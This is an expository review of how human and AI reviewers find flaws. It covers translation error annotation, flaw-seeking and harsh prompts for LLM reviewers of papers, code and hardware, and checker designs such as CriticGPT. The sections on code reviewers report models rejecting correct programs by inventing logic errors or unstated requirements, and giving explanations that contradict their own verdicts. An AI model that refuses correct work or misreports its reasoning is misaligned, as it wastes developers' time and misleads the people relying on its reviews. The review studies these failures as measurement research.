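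WMT adopted ESA, and professional translators used it on nearly 50,000 outputs from the 2024 competition, according to *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025). In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) argue that these reviews were too hasty. They had 13 professional translators re-examine part of the English-to-Russian data with RATE, a more detailed method that has five severity levels and scores accuracy and fluency separately. They also had a less qualified group of their own repeat the work with ESA.

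In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tried instead to save time by showing professional translators several Japanese translations of a text side by side, so that the translators had to read the source only once.

| Study | Method | Time per segment | Errors marked per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kocmi and colleagues | MQM | 49 s | 0.53 |
| Kocmi and colleagues | ESA, two groups of reviewers | 34 s | 0.45 and 1.00 |
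| Popov and colleagues | ESA, original competition | 34 s | 0.65 |
| Popov and colleagues | ESA, repeated in-house | 2.5 min | 3.34 |
| Popov and colleagues | RATE, professional translators | 6.3 min | 4.66 |
| Zouhar and colleagues | ESA variant, one translation | 78 s | 1.9 |
| Zouhar and colleagues | ESA variant, three side by side | 54 s | 1.5 |

The studies used different languages and systems, so only comparisons within a study mean much. In the most telling one, two groups used ESA on the same Russian translations, and one marked five times as many errors as the other. Who the reviewers are and how long they spend matter more here than the form they fill in. Similarly, reviewers in the careful MQM campaign that Kocmi's team used as its standard marked 3.37 errors per segment, while the team's own MQM reviewers marked 0.53.

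Nobody checked whether the 4.66 errors marked per segment were real. The best evidence that many were is that the error points from RATE statistically separated all eight translations, whereas the original marks put them into four groups. Random nitpicks would have made the translations harder to separate, but a shared dislike of some systems' style could have made it easier. Most of the researchers work at Yandex, whose system was among the eight, but it came fifth on overall scores under both RATE and the original method.

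Showing three translations side by side cut reviewing time by 31% and reduced the average difference between reviewers' scores from 20 points out of 100 to 17. However, reviewers marked fewer errors per segment, although Zouhar's team had expected that an error in one translation would help them find errors in the next. The faster format may therefore have led them to miss some errors. When only one translation was on the screen, a clearer tutorial and a written description of each score band raised the number of errors marked from 2.8 to 3.5 and reduced disagreement, but reviewers took 16 seconds longer per segment.

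*MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) reports better ratings when reviewers corrected an existing list of errors, whether a person or a program had made it. Correcting a program's list saved reviewers 12% of their time on Chinese-to-English translations but only 2% on English-to-German ones.

### Noticing a flaw and letting it count

A reviewer can notice a flaw without recording it, or record it without letting it change the verdict. Kocmi's team found the first problem while testing whether reviewers were paying attention. In some segments, the team replaced part of the translation with random words, as in "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense."

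| | ESA | MQM |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers marked the random words | 56% | 76% |
| The original scored better than the garbled version | 86% | 78% |

ESA reviewers often lowered the score without marking the nonsense that was presumably the reason. This can't happen with MQM, where the score is calculated from the list of marked errors, so MQM's two percentages are close. The specialists' 76% is lower than one would expect for errors this crude. Some may have been careless, but Kocmi and colleagues suspect more generally that MQM's complexity leads reviewers to skip minor errors to save time.

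In the *EduPanel* study, twelve experts with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each, and could change their own scores. They knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that the researchers had altered 26 of the usable scores by at least two points. The experts objected to 44% of the altered scores and 10% of the sound ones. They caught inflated scores more often (51%) than harsh ones (40%).

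The experts rarely changed their own scores, revising 21% of them when the AI's score had been altered and 17% when it was sound. The team concludes that experts often recognised bad AI output without changing their ratings. But the errors were in the AI's scores of the videos, so an expert who gave a video's pacing a 4 and disagreed with an altered score of 1 had no reason to change the 4. Sound judgment would also produce a low revision rate, so the rate doesn't show that experts noticed flaws and then ignored them. It does show that their final scores alone would have hidden most of their objections.

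The narrator of a biology video placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase of cell division. All twelve experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one remarked that they didn't know enough about the subject to judge. The AI judge, which has to list possible factual errors with timestamps before any scoring begins, caught the error.

The two failures need different remedies. Reviewers who don't notice a wrong dose need more time, more knowledge or guidance on where to look. Reviewers who notice it but still pass the answer need a rule about what counts, for instance that any major error makes an answer unacceptable. Such a rule would have helped three developers in the code-review experiments who saw the SQL injection but weren't sure it was relevant. You can't tell which failure occurred from an overall score alone.

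### What lists handle badly

Reviewers can't highlight text that is missing, so translation researchers let them mark the source text, as in Google's version of MQM, or offer a "missing" tag on every segment, as in ESA. Kocmi's reviewers seem to have used the tag for important omissions. The number of missing-text errors correlated at −0.45 with the overall score, close to the −0.52 for major errors and far stronger than the −0.20 for minor ones.

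But a translation always comes with a source text to check it against. If the ear-infection answer never tells the parent when to see a doctor, the pharmacist has no source text that would reveal the omission. A "missing" tag would give her somewhere to record it, but she would first have to notice it, perhaps with the help of a list of what a complete answer contains.

Structural faults are also hard to mark. A summary can have the wrong emphasis even if every sentence is correct, and a translation can be stiff throughout. ESA reviewers account for these faults in the final score. The ESA tutorial includes a stilted German sentence that reviewers should score at about 70% without marking any errors.

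Popov and colleagues complain that MQM's core version has 36 subcategories, some of them overlapping, but none for common faults such as needless repetition. RATE still uses ten categories plus "Other", because developers learn little about what to fix from a bare list of error locations.

The more familiar complaint is that trivial faults pile up, as the five awkward phrases did, and weights help with this. In Google's German data, punctuation accounted for a fifth of all marked errors but less than 2% of the points that machine translations lost. The weight of 5 for a major error is also close to how reviewers judge. When Kocmi's team compared the errors that ESA reviewers marked with the scores they then gave, counting a major error as 4.8 minor ones gave the best match. That ratio reflects how translation reviewers judge quality, so a medical reviewer weighing the harm that a mistake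 does to a child would need a different one.

Even with weights, the MQM total doubles if a translator makes mistakes at the same rate in a text twice as long, although the quality is the same. An overall score given after listing the errors avoids this. In Kocmi's data, such scores also agreed better with the careful MQM campaign than totals calculated from the same reviewers' marks did (correlations of 0.23 and 0.17 for the first group of reviewers).

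These studies give little support to the worry that asking for a list pushes reviewers into objecting. In the careful MQM campaign, the professionals found no error in 31% of the segments. When the competition's raters gave the same translations a single score, they gave full marks to only 5%. People with a slider take off a few points without having to say why, whereas people asked for a list can report that nothing is wrong.

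The final score has the opposite weakness because it again depends on the reviewer's overall impression. A pharmacist can fail an otherwise excellent answer for one wrong dose, but can also excuse the dose because the rest reads well. A developer could use the score to rank answers, and count an answer as correct only if its list contains no major errors.

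## Flaw-seeking prompts given to AI reviewers

Few experiments on people have measured both how many flaws an instruction helps them catch and how much correct work it leads them to reject, mostly for practical reasons. An expert who has reviewed the refund program once will be influenced by that review the second time, so each instruction needs its own group of experts, and some experts must review correct versions too. These experiments are easier to run with an AI reviewer. A researcher can give one model the correct program and the flawed one, under each instruction, in four separate conversations that don't affect one another. AI reviewers also don't drop out when given a checklist, and the researcher can change one sentence of the prompt while keeping the rest the same.

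The results matter directly to developers who use AI reviewers, but how far they apply to human experts is less certain. The models in these experiments usually had no tools, so an instruction couldn't lead them to run a test or look up a dose, which is probably the main way it could improve an expert's judgment. Models also lack a human reviewer's incentive to keep a client or protect a fee. Repeating a review with the same model adds less than one might expect because its errors are consistent, so a thousand reviews by one model resemble one person's opinions on a thousand items more than the opinions of a thousand people. In *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), three models judged hardware designs five times each, and each model gave the same verdict all five times for 93–94% of the designs.

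### Telling a model to cross-check a paper

In the pilot for *ReviewerGPT?*, an early comparison of the two kinds of prompt, Liu and Shah (2023) found GPT-4's answers to targeted questions, such as whether a paper contained an error, much more useful than its response to a request to "write a review". They then wrote 13 short computer science papers with one error in each and asked GPT-4 to check the claims. It found the error in seven papers and occasionally called a correct claim false. Eight other models found none of the errors.

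Researchers still cite this as evidence for flaw-seeking prompts, and sometimes overstate what it showed. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) write in *FLAWS* that GPT-4 struggled with the 13 papers when asked for a holistic review and did better when told to find errors. But Liu and Shah used only error-checking prompts on those papers, so the comparison comes from the pilot.

Xi's team tested five newer models on 713 cases, each a machine-learning paper with a seeded error that undermined one of its main claims. Some papers appeared twice with different errors. The models were told to pick out the passages most likely to contain a serious error. GPT-5 did best, with the right passage among its top three guesses in 19.2% of cases and among its top ten in 39.1%. However, most of the ten guesses had to be wrong or about a different problem.

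Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, compared a general prompt with a flaw-seeking one on 165 full-length papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Alharbi put 145 errors into 55 of the papers and left the contradicting evidence in place, so that a careful reader could find each error. For example, an abstract might claim a 2.5-fold speed-up where the results reported 2.25. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral Large, then reviewed the papers.

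The flaw-seeking prompt instructed the models to check the numbers in the abstract against the results and tables, and claims about figures against the figures. With this prompt, the detection rate rose from 12.1% to 22.2%. A detection counted only if the review gave both the location and the nature of the error.

Alharbi tried the cross-checking prompt only on manuscripts that contained seeded errors, so we don't know whether this gain would come with more false objections to clean manuscripts. There is some reason to worry that it would, because half of the reviews that the models wrote from text alone described figures they had never received, and the cross-checking prompt directed them to figures.

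The prompt also described the kinds of error that Alharbi had planted, much as Braz and colleagues' security instruction did for code, so the study shows the effect of telling a model where to look. Another weakness is that Pixtral Large proposed the errors, reviewed the papers and judged whether the reviews had found the errors, although a human check of 63 of its judgments found 92% agreement.

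Both models were very lenient, giving every group of papers an average score between 7.0 and 8.1 out of 10. This included the clear rejections, which human reviewers had scored 3.4 on average. Prompting such lenient reviewers to look for flaws could improve their reviews a lot. AI reviewers of code, by contrast, tend to object often even without such a prompt.

### Asking for a verdict, an explanation and a fix

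The fullest test of prompts on correct and flawed work is by Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*. They took three public collections of short Python tasks, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, and paired a correct program with a buggy one for each task. Five models then judged the programs one at a time, without running them, under three prompts:

- The direct prompt asked only whether the code met the requirement, yes or no.
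- The second prompt asked for the same verdict and a short explanation.
- The full prompt asked for a verdict and, if it was no, an explanation and a corrected program.

The prompts differed in what the model had to report, just as instructions to human reviewers can ask for either a list or a score. None of the prompts told the model to assume that the code had a bug.

Jin and Chen treat "meets the requirement" as the positive result, so their "false negative" is a rejected correct program (a false alarm here) and their "false positive" is an accepted buggy one (a miss here). The table shows the results on HumanEval for the direct prompt, the prompt with an explanation, and the full prompt, in that order.

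| Model | False alarms (correct programs rejected) | Misses (buggy programs accepted) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% → 58.5% → 73.2% | 2.4% → 0% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% → 34.1% → 36.0% | 2.4% → 1.2% → 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% → 23.2% → 34.1% | 8.5% → 7.3% → 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% → 86.6% → 84.1% | 17.1% → 6.7% → 6.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% → 31.1% → 48.8% | 6.7% → 14.6% → 4.9% |

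The increase in false alarms is clearest for GPT-4o. On HumanEval's 164 tasks, it missed 4 bugs and rejected 43 correct programs under the direct prompt. When asked for an explanation, it caught those 4 bugs but rejected 53 more correct programs. When asked for a fix as well, it rejected another 24, although there were no missed bugs left to catch.

Half the programs in this set are buggy. At that proportion, switching from the direct prompt to the full one is worthwhile only if a miss is at least about 19 times as bad as a false alarm. If only 5% of the programs were buggy and the miss and false-alarm rates stayed the same, a miss would have to be more than 360 times as bad.

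Mistral instead became more lenient when asked for an explanation. It rejected fewer correct programs on HumanEval and accepted more than twice as many buggy ones, and it moved in the same direction on MBPP. Asking for a fix then made it stricter than it had been at the start. Claude and Gemini also became slightly more lenient in places when asked only to explain. The full prompt had a much more consistent effect, with models rejecting more correct programs than under the direct prompt in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark.

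This differs from the evidence on people, since professional translators who had to list errors judged more segments flawless than raters who gave a single score. One possible reason is that two of the three steps in the full prompt apply only when the verdict is "no", which may lead a model to treat "no" as the expected answer. Jin and Chen acknowledge that a longer prompt may signal different review criteria. They tried only one wording of each prompt, so the wording could explain part of the effect.

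### Mostly a change of threshold

Claude's results show how the full prompt changed sensitivity (d′) and the threshold (c). A negative c means that the reviewer objects readily. On HumanEval under the direct prompt, Claude rejected 97.6% of the buggy programs and 26.2% of the correct ones, so d′ is 1.97 + 0.64 = 2.61 and c is −½ (1.97 − 0.64) = −0.67. The table gives the same calculation for the full prompt and for MBPP, which has more than three times as many tasks as HumanEval.

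| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | HumanEval, direct | HumanEval, full | MBPP, direct | MBPP, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 97.6% | 99.4% | 93.4% | 94.6% |
| False-alarm rate | 26.2% | 36.0% | 58.5% | 62.3% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 2.61 | 2.87 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| Threshold, c | −0.67 | −1.07 | −0.86 | −0.96 |

On HumanEval the threshold fell by 0.41 and d′ rose by 0.26, but the rise in d′ depends on three programs. Claude missed 4 of 164 bugs under the direct prompt and 1 under the full prompt, and the gain would have disappeared if it had missed one more under the full prompt. The fall in threshold is better supported because it also reflects 16 additional rejections of correct programs (59 against 43). On MBPP, Claude missed 35 bugs under the direct prompt and 29 under the full prompt, and d′ didn't change.

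Jin and Chen later reran the full prompt as the baseline for another experiment. On HumanEval, Claude rejected 46.0% of the correct programs in this run, up from 36.0%, and accepted 1.9% of the buggy ones. That gives a d′ of 2.18, which is lower than under the direct prompt, and a c of −0.99, which is close to the earlier value. Whether the full prompt raised or lowered sensitivity therefore depends on the run, but the threshold was lower than under the direct prompt in both. Small differences between prompts call for caution, because Claude's false-alarm rate changed as much between two runs of the same prompt as it did between the direct and full prompts.

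Gemini fits the same pattern. Its d′ on HumanEval was about 2.0 under both prompts, while c fell from −0.36 to −0.59. Llama became stricter but also worse at discriminating, with d′ falling from 0.77 to 0.55. GPT-4o's result is hard to interpret because it caught every bug under the full prompt. Its log-linear-corrected d′ fell from about 2.6 to 2.1, but with a detection rate of 100%, much of that estimate depends on the correction. None of these figures suggests that asking for explanations and fixes made the models noticeably better at telling good code from bad.

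### What the false objections were about

The models gave reasons for 4,190 rejections of correct programs, and Jin and Chen sorted them into twelve categories.

| Main reason given | What the model did | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Logic error | Claimed that the algorithm was wrong or lacked a step, often without an input that would show it | 48.2% |
| Added requirement | Faulted the code for breaking a rule that the task never stated | 14.1% |
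| Boundary error | Claimed an off-by-one mistake where the code was right | 13.2% |
| Misread specification | Misunderstood or overlooked part of the task | 11.7% |
| Eight others | Exaggerated rare cases, assumed the wrong input type, imagined a crash, complained about speed or style, and so on | 12.8% |

The models mostly alleged serious errors that weren't there. Complaints about speed, style and numerical precision, the nitpicking people usually fear from fault-finders, made up only a small part of the total. The full prompt told the models to ignore indentation and missing type hints, but telling a reviewer to ignore trivia doesn't prevent it from inventing a logic error. Jin and Chen suggest requiring the reviewer to cite the clause of the task that the code violates and to give a specific input on which it fails, which makes the claim possible to check.

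Some of the objections may have been fair. Jin and Chen concede that a model might reject the official solution because it read an ambiguous task description in another reasonable way. Mahmud found a similar case in hardware, where all 12 models rejected a supposedly correct design whose specification didn't match it.

Some explanations also contradicted their own verdicts. Jin and Chen used GPT-4o to check each explanation against its verdict and found 61 contradictions from GPT-4o as a reviewer and 147 from Gemini. In 93% of GPT-4o's contradictions, it had rejected the program but then described it as acceptable. Gemini did the reverse in 88% of its contradictions, accepting a program while describing defects in it.

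Even when the models correctly rejected buggy programs under the full prompt, they often misidentified the bug. Their explanations matched the recorded symptom, such as a wrong result, 91–100% of the time, but matched the recorded type of bug only 38–75% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark. In one program, a loop for counting digits stopped when the number reached 12 instead of 0. The model correctly predicted wrong counts but described the bug as missing logic rather than a single incorrect value. Scoring only the verdict would give the model full credit, but a programmer who relied on its explanation could end up rewriting correct code.

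### Running the code to test an objection

Jin and Chen's remedy uses the model's fix as evidence. When a model rejects a program and offers a corrected version, their filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the task description. These runs have four main outcomes.

| Original program | Model's fix | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | Overturns the rejection, because the fix changed nothing that mattered |
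| Passes | Fails | Overturns the rejection, because the fix broke working code |
| Fails | Passes | Keeps the rejection |
| Fails | Fails | Falls back on the benchmark's tests and lets the model judge again, up to twice |

Averaged over the five models, false alarms fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. The share of buggy programs that a model accepted rose by at most 2.5 percentage points. For Claude on HumanEval, d′ rose from 2.18 to 3.23. Unlike the longer prompts, the filter separated correct programs from buggy ones more sharply, presumably because it added evidence that the model didn't have when it read the code.

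These figures probably overstate how well the method works. The filter includes the benchmark's own tests, which a correct solution should pass, so it has something close to an answer key. A developer who already had those tests could run them without a reviewer. If a model wrote the only tests, the filter would probably save fewer correct programs from rejection and might pass more buggy ones. Jin and Chen noticed the problem with buggy programs on QuixBugs, which they say has limited tests.

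### Reasoning before the verdict

In all three of their prompts, Jin and Chen tell the model to give its verdict before explaining it. A language model generates its answer one token at a time, so it has already written the verdict when it starts the explanation. Mahmud's experiments suggest that this order matters a great deal for some models.

Mahmud collected 114 pairs of designs written in register-transfer level code, which describes how a digital circuit moves and processes data. Each pair had one correct and one buggy design, and Mahmud confirmed the labels by simulation. Twelve models each received one design at a time with its specification and had to call it correct or buggy, or abstain. In total, they rejected correct designs 325 times and missed bugs 59 times.

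| Model | Bugs missed | Correct designs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% |

Llama accounts for 30 of the 59 missed bugs. The other eleven models missed at most 3.5% each and differed mainly in how much correct code they judged wrong. So the tendency that Jin and Chen found in older models persists in some newer ones, though not in the best. The causes were also similar, including misapplied rules of the programming language and requirements that the specification didn't contain. Mahmud's standard prompt may have encouraged this a little, since it told the models not to assume that code with valid syntax works correctly. He didn't test a version without that instruction.

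The standard prompt asked for the verdict and then a short reason. An alternative prompt asked for the reason first and told the model to trace the circuit's signals and timing step by step. With the alternative, the share of correct verdicts rose by 11 to 16 percentage points for three models that normally answer briefly, mostly because they rejected fewer correct designs. GPT-4.1 rose from 70% to 86%. Models that already reasoned at length changed little.

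Mahmud then tested the two changes separately on those three models. Putting the reason first, without the instruction to trace the circuit, raised accuracy by 8 points on average. Adding the instruction while keeping the verdict first tripled the length of the answers and lowered accuracy by about a point. Together, the two changes raised accuracy by about 7 points more than the sum of their separate effects.

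In 15 responses under the standard prompt, a model gave its verdict, worked through the design and then reached the opposite conclusion. Gemma 4, for example, passed one design, then correctly explained that the design performed the wrong logical operation. When the reason came before the verdict, all 15 verdicts were correct.

The improvement looks like more than a change of threshold. Under the standard prompt, GPT-4.1 had a d′ of about 1.9. On a set that is half buggy, a reviewer with that sensitivity can get at most about 83% of verdicts right, wherever the threshold is. With the changed prompt, GPT-4.1 scored 86%. The margin is small for 228 designs, and the calculation assumes curves of equal width, but most of the improvement came without the large increase in missed bugs that simply becoming more lenient would have caused.

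Jin and Chen's requests for explanations brought so little benefit partly because the explanation came after the verdict, too late to inform it. This order doesn't explain why the requests raised false alarms. The parallel with people is loose, because a pharmacist can work out the dose before ticking a box at the top of the form, but a model without hidden reasoning can't work through the problem before writing a verdict that comes first.

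A prompt that performs well on seeded flaws, which Jin and Chen and Alharbi both used, may do less well on the mistakes that models actually make. Mahmud tested models on 42 designs that each had a real bug, written by a language model, and an artificial one. The models missed the real bug in 28 of 504 cases and the artificial one in 9 of 504. The artificial bugs changed a single operator or value, whereas the real ones were in code that a model had written to look right.

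Two other models checked the reasons behind the verdicts, with a third settling disagreements and a human check of the doubtful cases. They found that 94% of correct rejections named the real defect, but the results changed the assessment of some reviewers. Llama rejected 74% of the buggy designs but correctly explained the fault in only 41%. Much of its apparent skill came from rejecting a great many designs.

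### Harsh wording

Some developers tell an AI reviewer to be tough without telling it where to look for flaws. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Overton tried this on explanations that four models had written for their sentiment judgments of 400 texts. The judge, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, scored the explanations from 1 to 5 on nine criteria. Overton then added three lines to the prompt, including one that told the judge to act as an "extremely harsh, but fair evaluator".

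The scores fell on nearly every criterion and spread out more. Overton regards this as an improvement, since the original scores were so generous that they hardly distinguished one answer from another. But he had no answer key, and a wider spread isn't necessarily more accurate. His own figures give some reason for doubt. The judge, GPT-OSS, was also one of the four models under review, and he describes it as a high performer on the sentiment task and Gemma 3 as a weak one. GPT-OSS's average across the nine criteria was slightly higher than Gemma's under the ordinary prompt (4.55 against 4.52) but lower under the harsh one (4.30 against 4.34), mainly because its coherence score fell from 4.86 to 3.63.

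A blunter prompt, to recommend rejection and give a low score, lowers scores without spreading them out. In *Are Large Language Models Better Peer-Reviewers Than Humans?*, Bonifazi, Buratti and colleagues had three models review 400 conference papers, first without this prompt and then with it. GPT-4o mini's average for ICLR papers fell from 5.5 to 4.0, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 4.5 to 3.1. Scores also varied less than before for every model at both conferences. The models had already been poor at telling accepted papers from rejected ones, and there's no sign that demanding rejection would help. Bonifazi's team didn't check whether the harsher reviews found more real faults.

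## Separating the search for flaws from the check on them

Telling a reviewer to be harsh produces more objections, but someone still has to check which are true. In one design, the first reviewer only looks for flaws and may object on thin evidence. A second party, who can be another expert, a model or someone running a test, then decides whether each objection holds. Only objections that pass this check count against the output.

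The hunter and the checker can then use different thresholds. The hunter's can be low, because a groundless objection that the checker catches does no harm beyond wasting some of the checker's time.

### From objection to verdict

The table follows two objections to the invented refund program, which mishandles orders returned on the last permitted day.

| Step | A true objection | A false objection |
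|---|---|---|
| Hunt for flaws | The tester reads the date comparison | The tester reads the loop over the items |
| State the claim and its location | "This line refuses returns on the last permitted day" | "This loop crashes if the order is empty" |
| Try to confirm it | The checker runs such a return, and the program refuses the refund | The checker runs an empty order, and the program correctly returns zero |
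| Keep or drop it | Keep | Drop |
| Give the verdict | The program is incorrect | No effect |

A reviewer's claim about a flaw has to be specific enough to check. "The date handling looks fragile" gives the checker nothing to test. The checker could run a test on code or consult a reference work for a medical answer, but some claims can't be checked either way. The developer therefore needs a rule for whether to drop these claims, keep them, or pass them to another expert. Dropping them protects correct outputs but may let real flaws through.

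The invented flaw-seeking panel, which caught 28 of 40 flawed outputs and wrongly rejected 32 of 160 correct ones, can illustrate the effect of a check. Suppose that each rejection rests on one objection and that all 28 objections to flawed outputs name the real flaw. A careful checker upholds 25 of the 28 true objections and 8 of the 32 false ones. A checker who tosses a coin upholds half of each.

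| | Holistic panel | Flaw-seeking panel alone | With a careful checker | With a coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed outputs caught, of 40 | 16 | 28 | 25 | 14 |
| Correct outputs rejected, of 160 | 8 | 32 | 8 | 16 |
| Precision | 67% | 47% | 76% | 47% |
| Right verdicts, of 200 | 168 | 156 | 177 | 158 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.39 | 1.37 | 1.96 | 0.90 |

With the careful checker, the panel catches nine more flaws than the holistic panel and rejects no more correct work. The coin toss discards half of the flaws the panel finds, yet it also raises the number of right verdicts, from 156 to 158, only because most outputs are correct.

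If the hunter's detection and false-alarm rates are H and F, and the checker upholds a share h of the true objections and f of the false ones, their combined rates are H × h and F × f. The odds that an upheld objection is true are h/f times the odds before the check. Here h/f is about 3.6, so the odds rise from 28:32 to 25:8.

The careful checker removes 24 false alarms but also removes 3 real flaws, so the check is worthwhile, leaving aside the checker's time, unless a miss is more than 8 times as bad as a false alarm. This threshold would be 38 times if only 5% of the outputs were flawed, and 2 times if half were. A second step is therefore most useful when the model under review is usually right.

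### The flaws that a check loses

Checking cannot recover the 12 flaws that the panel never reported. Finding them takes more searching, and adding reviewers helps if they notice different things. In Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, the best AI reviewer caught 71.6% of the errors that the team had inserted into research papers, and six models together caught 83.3%. Adding reviewers also produces more false objections, which makes more work for the checker.

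The three flaws that the careful checker dropped are unlikely to be a random sample. Suppose a test or reference work could settle 20 of the panel's 28 finds, such as a crash or a wrong dose, and the other 8 were matters of judgment, such as a summary with the wrong emphasis. The checker might confirm all 20 but only 5 of the 8. The flaws most likely to be dropped are then the subtle ones, which are often the reason for hiring an expert.

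The checker also needs enough time. Maja Trębacz works on the AI reviewer that OpenAI uses on its own code. In a talk, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025), she said that she had more than once thought one of its comments on her code was wrong, and only after an hour's digging found that it was right. A checker with ten minutes would have rejected those comments. She also said that the very experienced engineers OpenAI had hired to judge such comments found it hard to tell whether a comment was correct when the code wasn't theirs.

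Results from Nguyen's team also hint that filtering can make a system miss flaws. One of the systems they tested, 'coarse, sends different parts of a paper to different AI agents, and an editorial step then removes duplicates and filters the comments. With each of the four cheaper models the team tried, 'coarse caught fewer of the inserted errors than a single prompt did (12.8% against 31.4% with Grok 4.1 Fast, for example). The filter may explain part of the gap, but the systems differ in other ways too.

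A cheaper variant has the model that searches for flaws also check them. The prompt for OpenAIReview, the best system in the study, tells the model to check whether the surrounding text resolves a concern before reporting it. With every model, OpenAIReview caught more errors than the single prompt did. But when the team put it online and collected feedback on 1,360 reviews, the most common complaints were still false positives and nitpicks.

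### Assigned opponents and sincere ones

A reviewer told to break a program has to argue against it regardless of her own opinion. In 1587, the Catholic Church similarly appointed a "devil's advocate" to argue against each candidate for sainthood. Managers later borrowed the idea for business decisions, and psychologists have tested how well it works.

The best-known critic of the practice is the social psychologist Charlan Nemeth, who describes two of her experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, four people sat at a table, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much compensation to award in a personal injury case. Each participant favoured a low sum and read messages that supposedly came from the other three, but the researchers had written them all. In some groups, one of the three supposedly argued for a high sum. The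 arguments were the same each time, but some participants were told that this was the person's real opinion and others that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter produced more thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for the view they already held.

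The second experiment, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), tested whether a devil's advocate would do better if the others knew her real opinion. Groups discussed a management problem over eight rounds, and again the dissenter's messages came from a script. She was sincere in one condition and played devil's advocate in the other three, where the group either did not know her real opinion, knew that it opposed her argument, or knew that it matched. Participants then proposed as many solutions as they could. Only sincere dissent led to more and better solutions. Even a devil's advocate known to believe her own argument did no better than the other two.

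Nemeth measured how broadly people thought. Broader thinking may lead to better decisions, but neither experiment had a right answer to find, and her account gives no figures. The results for devil's advocates are more favourable when researchers compare them with no challenge at all. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 summary by Charles Schwenk, who found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than those who were not. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups in free discussion, but had more personal friction.

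Two experiments with three-person groups varied real disagreement and devil's advocacy separately. In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), a study of 201 employees and managers, real disagreement was better than a devil's advocate at stopping groups from looking only for information that supported their favourite option. Greitemeyer, Schultz-Hardt and Frey studied groups deciding whether to keep putting money into a losing option, and found that groups were less inclined to persist when they both disagreed from the start and used a devil's advocate.

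So an assigned opponent is probably better than none, and a sincere one better still. Nemeth suggests that people treat a role-player differently because nobody can persuade someone who is acting a part to change position. Sincerity matters more when the checker has only arguments to go on, as with a claim about a summary's emphasis, than when the checker can run a test, as with a claim that a refund program fails on the last permitted day. When no test is possible, a developer could ask two experts to judge the output independently and send only their real disagreements to a third.

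Nemeth's first result is also a reason not to let the original rater act as checker. Her participants already held a view, and an assigned attack on it mostly led them to defend it further.

### CriticGPT

In 2024 OpenAI tried this division of labour with a model searching for flaws. McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to read a question and an answer containing code, quote suspicious passages and comment on each.

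To create the training data, contractors edited ChatGPT's answers to insert subtle bugs, and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They were also asked to make sure that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI did not enforce this strictly, but the bugs became noticeably harder to find. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew what the bug was, they could tell which critiques had found it. When OpenAI left out the inserted bugs, raters agreed less about which critiques were better and the resulting critics were much worse.

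Longer critiques catch more bugs but also invent more, and the team made this tradeoff adjustable. A search procedure repeatedly forces the critic to quote another passage and comment on it, and keeps the continuations that the reward model scores highest. From 28 candidate critiques, it then picks the one with the highest sum of reward-model score and a fixed bonus for each quoted passage. Raising the bonus favours longer critiques. The four values the team tried gave about two, three, four and five comments per critique.

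This setting works much like the threshold in signal detection theory. McAleese and colleagues did not know which value would be best for training a model. Finding out would have required a separate set of training data for each value, which they considered too expensive.

Adding people gave a better result. Contractors who worked without help spent about fifty minutes on each review, missed many bugs and invented few. Another group started with the critic's comments already in the review form and could keep, edit or delete them, or add their own. They often kept or deleted comments and less often added them, so they worked largely as checkers. Their reviews were about as comprehensive as the critic's and contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks, though still more than unaided people produced. No setting of the search alone matched this combination.

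The code snippets were short, however, and each seeded bug had a written description. McAleese and colleagues did not study bugs spread over many lines, which are hard to localise and presumably hard for a checker to confirm.

### OpenAI's code reviewer

OpenAI's later reviewer works on real projects, where the checker is the programmer whose change is under review. As Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain in a post that shares its title with the talk, the company accepted a modest loss of real bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms. Their reason is that programmers stop using a noisy tool, and a tool nobody uses catches nothing. They want the reviewer to make only comments for which this sum is positive:

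P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a real bug would take two hours to repair later, checking a comment takes the programmer 10 minutes, and a false alarm does additional harm equivalent to losing 20 minutes. The comment is worth making if its chance of being right exceeds about 21%. If the problem would take only five minutes to repair later, the comment isn't worth making even when it is certainly right. This rule resembles the cost-based threshold for an expert's objections, but it also counts the time spent checking true comments, so it screens out nitpicks too.

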